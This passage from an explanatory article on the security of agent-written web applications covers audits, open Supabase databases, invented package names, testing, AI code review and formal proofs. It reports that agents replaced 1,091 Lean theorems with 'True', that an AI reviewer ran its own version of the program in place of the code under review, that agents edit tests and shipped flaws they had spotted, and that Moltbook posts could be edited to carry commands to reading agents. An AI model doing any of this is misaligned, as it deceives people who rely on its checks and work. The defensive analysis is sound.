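Deng and colleagues did not audit similar applications written by people, so their study can't show that agents write less secure applications than humans do. They print OWASP's figures beside their own but warn against comparing the two directly. The two datasets cover different software and used different methods to find flaws. Deng and colleagues used four AI audits, attempts on the live site and two human reviewers, which together will uncover problems that a routine scan would miss. The rate of broken access control is 3.74% in OWASP's data and 64% in the audit, but this difference doesn't show that vibe-coded applications are 17 times worse. From the comparison, Deng and colleagues conclude only that injection and authentication failures rank higher among the problems in their applications than they do in OWASP's data.

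The study has other limits. All 200 applications had public code, and some of the flaws, such as the published backup, exist only because the code is public. The applications came from users of two tools, though the main findings held for each tool separately. Claude Code was also one of the auditors of code it had written. The 91% figure counts every live application equally, including any demos that have no real users or data to protect. The flaws were also not inevitable. When the researchers gave 70 of the tasks to GPT-5.6 Terra with a short, ordinary prompt, the same flaw returned in only about a quarter of the runs.

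SWE-chat provides the kind of comparison that the audit lacks. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for likely vulnerabilities, on each repository before and after every commit, and counted the new warnings in the files that the commit had changed:

| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Agent (at least 99%) | 0.47 |
| Agent and human together | 0.15 |
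| Human | 0.12 |

The agent's code had almost four times as many warnings per line as the human's. In all three groups, commits introduced more flagged flaws than they removed.

A Semgrep warning marks only a possible flaw, and nobody confirmed these by attacking a live site. The three groups may also have been doing different work. If developers leave whole new web features to the agent and write small repairs themselves, the agent's lines will contain more places for Semgrep to flag. The low rate for shared code could mean that people who write part of the code also catch the agent's mistakes, or that careful developers are more likely to stay involved.

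For a person who can't program, the alternative to a vibe-coded site is often no site. The physiotherapist would otherwise have kept her appointments in a paper diary or paid for an established booking service. None of the comparisons includes either option.

### Databases that anyone could read

In the best-documented exposures of vibe-coded applications, the database had no rules about who could read it. A traditional website has a server between the visitor and the database, and the server's code controls what data is sent. In many sites built with Lovable, the page in the visitor's browser instead sends requests straight to a database, often hosted by Supabase, with a key that anyone can find in the page's code.

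Supabase intends that key to be public. It identifies the project, and the database itself has to decide which rows each visitor may see. The feature that does this is called *row-level security*. If the booking site worked this way, it would need a rule like this one:

```sql
ALTER TABLE appointments ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY "Clients see only their own appointments"
ON appointments FOR SELECT TO authenticated
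USING (auth.uid() = client_id);
```

The first command turns the protection on, and the second lets a logged-in client read a row only if it contains that client's number. Without these commands, the site looks the same to an honest client because the page requests only her appointments. A functional test that logs in as a client and checks her appointments still passes. But a visitor can change the request in the browser to fetch every row, and the database sends them all.

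In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding this flaw in March 2025 on Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. He changed one request and obtained the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague then wrote a program to check the 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. It found inadequate rules in 170 of them, or 10.3%, exposing names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for other services. The program checked only home pages and did not log in, so it probably missed some flaws.

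Palmer worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable and so had an interest in the result. But an engineer at Palantir, a data analysis company, independently found the same problem three weeks later and extracted people's debts and home addresses. In late April, Lovable added a security scanner. According to Palmer, it checked whether a table had a rule but not what the rule allowed. A rule ending in `USING (true)`, which admits everybody, would have passed.

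A month later, Palmer returned to Linkable and found that the site now restricted what logged-in users could read. When he removed the part of the request that identified him as logged in, the restriction no longer applied. He could also write to the database, and he added a record marking him as having paid.

Palmer published the flaw at the end of May under the number CVE-2025-48757 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data (National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, 2025).

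An owner could have caught the flaw without reading the rules. The technical notice, *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), advises owners to request data they should not be able to see, first without logging in and then as one user asking for another's records. This is the security test from the beginning of the physiotherapist's story, in which one client tries to open another's appointment. Lovable was better placed than its customers to prevent the flaw, because it could have refused to publish any site with an unprotected table.

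The same mistake exposed data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that was briefly famous in January 2026. Its founder had announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" and only had a vision for the technical architecture. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the Supabase key in its code within minutes. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database had no row-level security, so anyone could read 1.5 million access tokens, each of which gave control of an agent's account, along with 35,000 email addresses and about 4,000 private conversations. In some of these conversations, agents had shared keys for their users' OpenAI accounts.

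Visitors could also change any post. This was more dangerous on Moltbook than on most social networks because its readers were agents, which can treat text they read as instructions. An attacker could have edited posts to give commands to thousands of agents at once.

Moltbook's team responded quickly, but needed four rounds of repairs over about three hours. The first protected three tables. The second protected several more, but Wiz found that it could still edit posts. After the team fixed that, Wiz found more exposed tables, including one with almost 30,000 email addresses. Each repair fixed the places that somebody had pointed out, much as the agent in Deng and colleagues' example protected the new routes and left the old ones open. A security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the exposure separately, and the founder could have found it by sending one request without a login. Gal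 Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that his company had found the same simple exposure in many other vibe-coded applications.

In November 2026, a much larger check of Lovable applications found that the problem persisted. According to MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026), Crissy Field examined 159,041 applications and found open databases in 24,664 of them (15.5%). The exposed material included passports, contracts and more than 200,000 messages. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) puts the number of applications leaking private data at about 4,000, or 2.5%. Both figures could be right, because an open table may hold public information, such as a price list, but the two accounts don't establish whether this explains the difference.

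Even the lower figure means thousands of sites, a year and a half after Palmer published the flaw. The rise from 10.3% to 15.5% is not evidence of a trend, because Palmer checked the home pages of applications that Lovable had chosen to showcase, while the later check covered about a hundred times as many. People also left databases open long before coding agents existed, but someone can now put a database online without ever learning that it needs access rules.

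### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on *packages*, pieces of code that other people have published for anyone to install. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that does not exist. Anyone can register an unused name in the public package collections, so an attacker can find a name that models have invented and publish malicious code under it. If another user's agent later produces the same name, it may install the attacker's code.

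In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million package names in that code, 19.7% did not exist. These included more than 205,000 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

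An attacker needs a name that models will invent again. When the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. An attacker could find the useful names by asking a model the ordinary questions its users ask and noting which invented names recur.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and they wrote code without trying to install anything. When a coding agent tries to install a package that does not exist, the installation fails, and the agent reads the error and looks for another package, so far fewer invented names should remain in finished software today. This protection disappears once an attacker has registered the name. The installation then succeeds, the malicious package may do what the agent expected, and the tests pass. Some packages run code as soon as they are installed, before any test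 begins.

The physiotherapist could not spot an invented package name among a few dozen real ones. The harness could check how old a package is and how many people use it before installing it, or allow only packages from an approved list. Real packages with known flaws are a more ordinary danger. Deng and colleagues found supply chain failures, the OWASP category for problems with outside components, in 28% of the applications they audited. They also list updating vulnerable packages among the steps that agents leave to users who don't know about them.

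### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech's SSLab starts instead from published vulnerabilities. Its *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 for the period from May 2025 to March 24, 2026 that the lab traces to code written by AI tools. The lab rates 43 of them as high or critical.

According to the project's description, Vibe Security Radar attributes a vulnerability to a tool by working back from the commit that fixed it. It uses *git blame*, a standard command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file, to find the commit that introduced the faulty lines. If that commit carries the signature of one of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, a language model examines the code and checks whether the commit caused the flaw or only touched the same file.

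One entry concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. Its code built a temporary file's path from an identifier that an outsider could choose, so an attacker could write files outside the intended folder. This is path traversal, as in the booking site's exercise sheets.

The number of cases per month rose quickly in early 2026. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 cases over seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* divides the 56 by month, with six in January, 15 in February and 35 in March.

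The true number is certainly higher, because the method works only when a tool has left a signature and nobody has removed it. OpenClaw's developers rely heavily on vibe coding but have stripped out most of the signatures. The project has more than 300 published security notices, and the researchers could confirm an AI tool's involvement in only about 20 of them. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, extrapolated from projects like OpenClaw to make an educated guess that the real total across open-source software is five to ten times what the Radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases.

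Signatures also distort the comparison between tools. Claude Code appears most often, largely because it always signs its commits, while GitHub Copilot's suggestions as a programmer types leave no trace. A signature also doesn't show whether a developer read the code, so some of the cases may not be vibe coding in Willison's sense.

The Radar had scanned 46,831 security notices and found a fix for 24% of them, or about 11,200. The 78 attributed cases are 0.7% of those. This figure can't be taken as the AI tools' share of new vulnerabilities, because of the missing signatures and because many of the flaws people report in a given month predate coding agents.

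At least two things other than worse code could explain the rise. First, people were using the tools more. By Zhao's account, Claude Code alone made over 4% of public commits on GitHub by early 2026. Without knowing how much agent-written code was in use each month, nobody can say whether that code was becoming more dangerous. Second, AI models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI counted about 2,500 high and critical CVEs from notable organisations in July 2026, around five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Any count of published flaws that extends past March will therefore grow even if agents write safer code.

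The catalogue also mainly covers software that many people install. A flaw that let a stranger download the client list from the physiotherapist's site would not normally receive a CVE number, so the Radar would have nothing to trace.

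## Instructions and automated checks that catch more

The easiest defence against a vulnerability is to ask the agent to avoid it. The prompts in SusVibes already included a one-line reminder to follow good security practice, but most of the agents' working patches were still insecure. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried two stronger instructions on Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. In one version, the agent first chose the likely weaknesses from a list of every type in the benchmark, then wrote the code with those in mind. In the other, the researchers told it which weakness the task was designed to expose.

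| Instruction | FuncPass | SecPass | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% |
| Agent names likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 35.5% |
| Researchers name the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 40.3% |

The gains in SecPass amount to five and six more secure patches out of 186 tasks. The agent tried each task only once, so these gains could be chance. When the agent named the weaknesses itself, it also produced 13 fewer working patches. Some patches that had been both working and secure under the general reminder no longer worked. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected what the feature had to do.

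The agent was also poor at guessing which types of weakness applied to a task. It chose about seven when only about one applied, so most of the attacks it tried to guard against weren't relevant. But even when the researchers named the weakness, 73% of the agent's working patches still had it, so poor guessing was not the main obstacle.

### Replaying 70 flaws with different requests

Deng and colleagues got a much bigger improvement by changing a few words. For each of 70 flaws from their audit of live applications, they restored the application to its state just before the flaw appeared. They asked an agent for the same feature again, without mentioning the security requirement, and judged by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

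The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra in its default harness, with a short request of the kind a non-expert would write. Seven other configurations each changed one thing from the baseline. With three runs per flaw, each configuration had 210 runs, for a total of 1,680.

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request asks for production-ready code | 23 | 11.0% |
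| Harness has a security skill | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Request adds detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

A *skill* is a set of written instructions that the harness can load for the agent, and this one covered hardening software against attack. The skill and the words "ready for production" each cut the flaws by more than half. The production wording helped most with rules that the user had never mentioned, such as scrambling passwords, where the flaw returned in 6% of runs instead of 24%. The skill did not reduce flaws from work that the agent had postponed and forgotten. Asking the agent to check its own changes made almost no difference.

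Detailed technical instructions made the results much worse. Deng and colleagues concluded from the session records that the agent followed the details literally and used less of its own judgement about security. These instructions left out the security requirement, so the finding doesn't count against detailed requests that include it. But it does give the physiotherapist a reason not to paste in technical advice she doesn't understand.

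Chance also affected the results. In 22% of cases, the flaw returned in only one or two of three identical runs. The physiotherapist could make the same request on two days and get a secure feature on only one of them.

In 90 (20.7%) of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. It often left a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the flaw. That may be enough for a developer who reads the code, but the physiotherapist would never see a comment. Deng and colleagues suggest that the harness should prevent a task from ending while a risk the agent has noticed is unresolved. A hook that stops the agent from finishing while its new code contains a "TODO" would be a crude version of this.

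These results seem to conflict with SusVibes, where even naming the exact weakness barely helped. Part of the reason is that the SusVibes agents already had a security reminder at baseline, so they may already have had the easy gain from any mention of security. Many of the flaws in the live applications were omissions that today's models can avoid, while the SusVibes flaws are mistakes that even experienced developers made in large projects. The model in the replay experiment was also about a year newer.

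The scoring also differs, because SecPass requires the feature to work, while Deng and colleagues counted only whether the flaw returned and did not report how many features worked. If the security wording made some features fail, as it did in SusVibes, their table would not show it. Asking for production-ready code is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, but it left one flaw in nine in place.

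### Tests from someone who hasn't seen the code

A check catches more faults if it doesn't rely on the agent's assumptions. For example, a colleague or a model in a new conversation can write tests from the request, without seeing the code, that specify what the software should do in particular cases. The tests that fail show where the code doesn't match the request. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models catch more faults this way than when they have just written the code. These tests can't catch faults that come from something the request leaves out, or from a phrase that both the agent and the test writer misread.

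Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much an outside verdict on an agent's code helps over a longer project. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. For each request, an agent started a new conversation and worked on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agents never learned the results.

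The ten models tested completed about 95% of requests when they started from correct code. At that rate, 36% of chains of 20 requests would succeed without a mistake (0.95²⁰), and the agents managed 39%. Everything worked at the end of 51% of chains, because the agents had happened to fix some of their earlier mistakes. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. A request that built on an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as one that started from correct code.

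Cuadron and Gupta then added one message, "verification failed", after each failed request and gave the agent one chance to repair its work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the agent did as well on the next request as if the mistake had never happened. But the extra round also raised the share of chains in which agents broke something that had been working, by 3 to 9 percentage points. For the two models on which the researchers tried it, naming the failed tests once helped as much as repeating the bare message about three times.

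The physiotherapist can send this kind of message without reading any code. If she tries each new feature before asking for the next and describes what went wrong, the agent gets information it evidently can't produce by itself.

### Stating a rule and letting the computer look for exceptions

An ordinary test checks one input that somebody chose. In *property-based testing*, somebody states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks it. The tool then reports the simplest failing input it can find.

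For the function that serves exercise sheets, the rule is that it may return a sheet or refuse, but must never return anything else. The physiotherapist could state that rule herself. With Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, it looks like this:

```python
sheets = [open(os.path.join(FOLDER, f)).read()
          for f in os.listdir(FOLDER)]
piece = st.sampled_from(["..", ".", "/", "knee.txt", "clients.csv"])

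@settings(max_examples=1000)
@given(piece, piece, piece)
def test_serves_only_sheets(a, b, c):
    try:
        text = read_sheet(a + b + c)
    except OSError:
        return                # refusing is allowed
    assert text in sheets
```

The test joins three pieces at random to make a file name. There are 125 ways to do this, and exactly one of them, `../clients.csv`, makes the function return the client list. A thousand random picks would miss it only about once in 3,000 attempts. The test therefore fails and reports the name that got through, and the agent can repair the function:

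```python
def read_sheet(name):
    if name not in os.listdir(FOLDER):
        raise FileNotFoundError(name)
    with open(os.path.join(FOLDER, name)) as file:
        return file.read()
```

The test caught the problem mainly because of the pieces chosen for building file names. If the tool had instead picked 14 characters at random from a keyboard of about a hundred, the chance of typing `../clients.csv` would have been one in 10²⁸ per attempt. So whoever writes the test still has to know roughly where trouble might come from, although "file names can contain dots and slashes" is much easier to think of than a particular attack. A property test also catches only violations of its rule. This one doesn't check who is asking for a file, so it would pass even if strangers could download sheets meant for clients.

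Some useful rules can be checked without knowing the expected answers. For example, Rinard tested part of the Axon compiler by checking that turning a program into text and reading it back in changed nothing. Every program failed at first because the code that wrote programs out declared each variable on its own line, while the code that read them in accepted only a single declaration. Fixing that mismatch exposed three more.

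### Testing the tests, and feeding a program nonsense

Besides a score, mutation testing produces a list of the planted faults that no test detected, each marking a line whose behaviour could change unnoticed. It can't reveal a missing check, as the original `read_sheet` showed, but once the check exists, it can show whether the tests protect it. Suppose the tool disables the check in the repaired function by replacing its condition with `False`. The agent's two original tests still pass, so they wouldn't catch a later agent removing the check while tidying up. The property test fails, so it would catch the removal.

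The main drawback is time. If a test suite takes 30 seconds and the tool plants 500 faults, the full run takes about four hours. Somebody also has to review the undetected faults, since some of them don't change the program's behaviour.

*Fuzzing* needs only a program that accepts input. A fuzzer runs the program on enormous numbers of generated inputs, often made by altering valid ones, and reports any that make it crash or hang. Many fuzzers also track which lines run and keep the inputs that reach new code. Fuzzing works well on code that reads files or messages from strangers. But a plain fuzzer detects only visible failures, so it wouldn't report the original `read_sheet` when it returns the client list without crashing.

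Comparing two programs that should agree removes part of this blind spot. Axon includes a mathematical model of the processor for which it produces instructions. Rinard's script generated random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, ran each one in the model and on a real processor, and compared the results. In one defect this exposed, the code for writing out certain instructions always used the same register (a storage slot in the processor), regardless of which one the program had named. Nothing crashed, but the two results differed. Few people building a booking site have a second one to compare it with, but when an agent is supposed to change only a function's structure, they can compare the new version with the old one.

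### Scanning code, packages and passwords

A static analysis tool compares the source code with a collection of rules and lists suspicious lines. The better tools trace data through the program. In the original `read_sheet`, such a tool could follow the name from a visitor's request to the command that opens a file, detect that nothing checks it on the way, and report a possible path traversal.

The tool comes with general rules, so it won't check that only the physiotherapist can see the reasons for visits unless someone writes a rule for that. This is a serious limitation, because broken access control was the most common kind of flaw in the audit by Deng and colleagues. Static analysis also produces false alarms, which a vibe coder can't tell from real flaws without help.

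*Dependency scanning* compares the packages a program uses, and their versions, with public lists of known vulnerabilities. The usual remedy for a match is to install a newer version. Scanning misses flaws that nobody has published and malicious packages that nobody has reported yet. Waiting before installing a new release helps with the malicious packages. According to *OpenAI and Hugging Face, Accelerating EDR Evasion, Google's Mantis*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, version 11 of the package installer pnpm refuses by default to install any package version less than 24 hours old, which gives others a day to discover an attack.

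*Secret scanning* searches a repository and its history for passwords and access keys, mostly by looking for text in a recognisable format. In the Caesar cipher case from the audit, the agent had shifted the letters of an OpenAI key, so the stored key began with `ul-qtpl-` instead of `sk-proj-`. A scanner looking for `sk-proj-` would miss it, but anyone who read the code could shift the letters back. A scanner may also miss a backup full of clients' names, because names don't look like keys. When a scanner does find a key in a public repository, the owner has to replace the key, because deleting the line still leaves the old version in the history.

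### How reliable AI auditors are

A language model can look for flaws that no fixed rule describes. The audit by Deng and colleagues is a good test of this because they recorded how many of the agents' reports passed each stage of checking. The four AI audits per application produced 11,150 reports. Most were repeats, and after the researchers merged these and removed flaws that an agent had not introduced, 2,125 candidates remained. The agent that tested these on the live sites kept 1,287, and human reviewers confirmed 1,186 of those.

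Only 56% of the distinct candidates were real flaws, compared with 92% of those the validating agent let through. That is encouraging for people who can't judge a report themselves, because an automated attempt to exploit each candidate removed most of the false alarms. The audit was also fairly quick, taking about 39 minutes of computing and 14 million tokens per application.

Missed flaws are harder to count. The same method found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a practice web shop deliberately built with vulnerabilities. Juice Shop and its solutions are public, so the models had probably learned about many of these flaws in training, although some were published only after training.

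*DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) reports a far lower figure. The best model in July, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 30.7% of the 231 flaws that people had identified in 50 files. The run took 3.6 hours and cost $56, and 96.3% of the model's reports were correct. Ubl and Dodds work for Vercel, a hosting company that makes a security scanner. Vercel built the benchmark from a project it keeps secret, so that models can't have learned the answers.

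The gap between 95.7% and 30.7% has several likely causes. Deng and colleagues pooled four audits by two agents, while Vercel scored single runs. The secret project may also contain subtler flaws than a practice site. As of July, the lower figure was probably the better guide to what one scan of unfamiliar code would find, but models are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, found 5.6% of the flaws, and Opus 5, released two months later, found 28.1%. A site can still be unsafe even if a scan reports no flaws.

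### AI code review and reviewers that share the author's model

Some teams have a second model review every patch before they merge it. This reviewer has to decide whether one change does what it should, whereas an auditor searches a whole application. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Anthropic's three 5.5 models on 90 patches that agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the repository and run code. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

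Opus at high effort accepted the fewest wrong patches, 45%, compared with 67% at low effort. Haiku at low effort accepted 78%. Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at any setting. Suppose 100 patches pass their tests and 17 are wrong, roughly the proportion for Django patches in the data that Shen and colleagues used. Opus at medium effort would accept about eight of the 17 wrong patches and reject about five correct ones. At nine cents per review, catching each wrong patch would cost about a dollar.

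Those figures may understate how well the reviewers performed. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check a requirement that wasn't in the bug report, so accepting those patches could be reasonable. The study's lead author works on a product that reviews patches in this way, but the published results are hardly favorable to it.

Cuadron and Gupta found model reviewers even less useful. They took wrong solutions from their chains, paired each with a correct solution to the same request by the same model, and had ten models judge each solution separately. The models were right 53% of the time. Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions. OpenAI's models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The wrong solutions were harder to catch than average because the models that wrote them had already tested them, missed the errors and declared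 them finished.

A reviewer that runs the code does not necessarily do better. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 very short programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty ones but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. In 168 of the 171 runs where it ran any code, it first replaced the program with its own version and ran that instead of the code under review.

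The argument for using a different model to review code is that two copies of the same model may miss the same problems. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper that argues agents should replace human inspection, concedes this risk and recommends several independent reviewers based on different models.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Only a third of the material was code, and Song could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews.

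The reviewer's ability clearly matters. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then review and rewrite each other's answers without running them:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

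GPT-5.5 considerably improved its own answers when it reviewed them, so a second look by the same model can be worthwhile. But it made Claude's answers worse, replacing 13 correct solutions with wrong ones and fixing only three. GPT-5.5's answers improved most when Claude reviewed them, but on these problems Claude alone did slightly better than the pair, at about half the price.

Models might also review their own code too leniently because they prefer it. *Style, Not Self* (2026) traces most of this preference to surface features. When only one of two solutions included a description of what the code does, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. Its preference for its own code disappeared once the researchers made the two solutions look alike. So a reviewer may favour code that looks well documented, whoever wrote it, and agents are very good at producing such code.

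AI review can also catch bugs that people miss. According to a reader's comment on LWN (2026), a Linux news site, the AI reviewer Sashiko found about half the bugs in a set of Linux patches that human reviewers had approved and that later needed fixes. The comment doesn't include the number of false alarms. An AI reviewer that catches half the bugs that people miss is well worth nine cents, as long as nobody treats its approval as proof that the code is correct.

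### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification does offer proof. Someone writes a *specification*, an exact mathematical statement of what the code must do, and a program checks every step of a proof that the code does it. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible input. Here is the old cancellation fee, with a proof, in the language Lean:

```lean
def fee (hours : Nat) : Nat :=
  if hours ≥ 24 then 0 else 20

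theorem free_a_day_ahead (hours : Nat) (h : hours ≥ 24) :
    fee hours = 0 := by
  unfold fee
  exact if_pos h
```

The theorem states that anyone who cancels at least 24 hours ahead pays nothing. If the agent wrote `>` instead of `≥` in the function, Lean would reject the proof. The agent also can't satisfy Lean by adding a special case for one test, because there are no test inputs to fit.

But the client who cancelled on Monday evening would still pay 20 dollars. The theorem is true, but its 24-hour rule is the agent's misreading of what the physiotherapist wanted. A proof shows that the code meets the specification, but the specification can still differ from what somebody meant, and the proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out.

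Verified compilers show how this works on a large scale. A fault in a compiler can introduce errors into every program it translates, so researchers have worked hard to prove compilers correct. The first verified version of CompCert, a compiler for the language C, took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed many coding agents in parallel to move the current version from the proof language Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The agents had the original proofs to work from, but they still had to reconstruct 4,908 of them. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction.

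The agents first translated the definitions and theorems, leaving most of the proofs for later. This code compiled without complaint. When other agents compared it with the original, they found that 1,091 of the theorems had become the single word `True`. In the fee example, that would look like this:

```lean
theorem free_a_day_ahead : True := trivial
```

Lean accepts this because `True` is always true, but the theorem no longer has anything to do with fees, so it is like a test that checks nothing. The agents needed 11 rounds of review to repair the statements before they started on the proofs. They could recognise the empty theorems because they could compare them with the original, but an agent that writes a specification from a one-paragraph request has no original to check against.

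The Axon compiler shows the same gap in a different place. Its proofs cover the translation itself, and in one case its proven checker rejected an optimisation that would have overwritten a value the program still needed. But the proofs rely on the model of the processor, and nobody can prove that a model matches a physical chip. Rinard's random tests found that the model put negative decimal numbers in the wrong order. A program that compared two such numbers could have gone wrong on a real computer even though every proof was valid. The other defects were also in the model or in the code for reading and writing text, which the proofs didn't cover.

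In each case, the remaining errors were in the parts that nobody had proved. That is still progress, because those parts are much smaller than the whole and testers know where to look. Wang and colleagues also report that after GPT-6 Astra reworked their compiler for 24 hours, the programs it compiled ran 11.7% faster than those from the original CompCert. The agent could make bold changes because the central theorem had to hold after each one.

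On the booking site, proof might make sense for a small piece of code that decides who may read which record. The specification could be that clients can read only their own appointments. The proof would not prevent an agent from adding a backup feature that copies the whole database to a public folder, because that feature would bypass the permission check.

### An order for running the checks

The quick checks should run on every change, and the slower ones before the site goes online or after a major change. Both kinds work best where the coding agent can't alter them, such as in a service that runs before each release, because agents sometimes edit the tests they are supposed to pass.

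1. **Before the agent starts**, ask for production-ready code and install a security skill. State the rules that matter in plain words, such as who may see what.
2. **On every change**, run the secret scanner, the dependency scanner and static analysis. They usually take seconds or minutes, and an agent can set them up once.
3. **Before the next request**, try the new feature, including as a second client and without logging in, and tell the agent exactly what went wrong.
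4. **For each feature that others will rely on**, have a model in a new conversation write tests from the request alone. Turn every rule that contains "never" or "only" into a property test.
5. **Before accepting a patch**, have the strongest available model review it in a fresh session, for about ten cents. Treat a rejection as a reason to investigate and an approval as weak evidence.
6. **Overnight**, run mutation testing on the code that handles money or permissions, and fuzz any code that reads files from strangers.
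7. **Before going online**, pay for a full AI audit that tries to exploit what it finds on a test copy of the site. A small site may cost tens of dollars, but Ubl and Dodds put a full pass over a large codebase with the best model at more than $5,000.
8. **For a small core that must not fail**, consider a formal proof, and have someone who understands the purpose read the specification.

After any repair, the cheap checks need to run again, because the repair is itself new code that nobody has read.

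## Human review: what it costs and when people skip it

Suppose the physiotherapist pays a freelance developer to read the booking site's code. He finds that the code applies a different cancellation rule to students and asks whether she wants that. No test covered this, because nobody had written down what students should pay. He then looks for *trust boundaries*, the points where data from an untrusted source reaches code that acts on it, such as between a visitor's browser and the server. If the agent hid the link to the client list but never made the server check who is asking for it, he can see that. He also notices that the outdated rule exists in two places and warns her that the next fix may change only one of them.

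A person can sometimes tell without reading any code that an agent has built the wrong thing. Willison quotes developers who had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review, after which nothing in their product worked. The agent had "made the insecure things secure by turning them off". The developers noticed because everything failed at once. If the agent had turned off one feature that customers rarely use, it might have taken someone who knew the product well to notice.

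Reviewers are less good at finding ordinary bugs. *The End of Code Review*, by Martin Monperrus of KTH in Stockholm, cites research at Microsoft from before coding agents existed. It found that reviewers there mostly commented on style, small improvements and what the author had intended, and seldom caught deep logic errors.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub, and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Some projects review little of anything, so the researchers also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories:

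| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 41% | 35% |
| By people only | 6% | 17% |
| By people and AI | 24% | 14% |

People reviewed agents' pull requests without AI much less often than they did each other's. But a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the pull requests in each group (the sum of the last two rows). The content of people's comments differed more. Instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, made up 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests and under 2% of those on people's. GitHub also doesn't record when a developer reads an agent's patch before submitting it, so some of the code counted as unreviewed had been read.

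Developers say they are stricter with agents' work than with people's. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 61% said they require more evidence before approving an agent's work. About 44% would block an agent's pull request if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a person's. They were also twice as likely to pause a review of an agent's pull request because they couldn't tell who was responsible for the code. Project records offer some support for this. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people go through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code.

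### Where review fails

Developers mention long patches more often than any other difficulty with review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 55% found large changes or changes to many files hard to review. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) supports this finding with an experiment in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Whether the revision was labeled as human or AI made no detectable difference.

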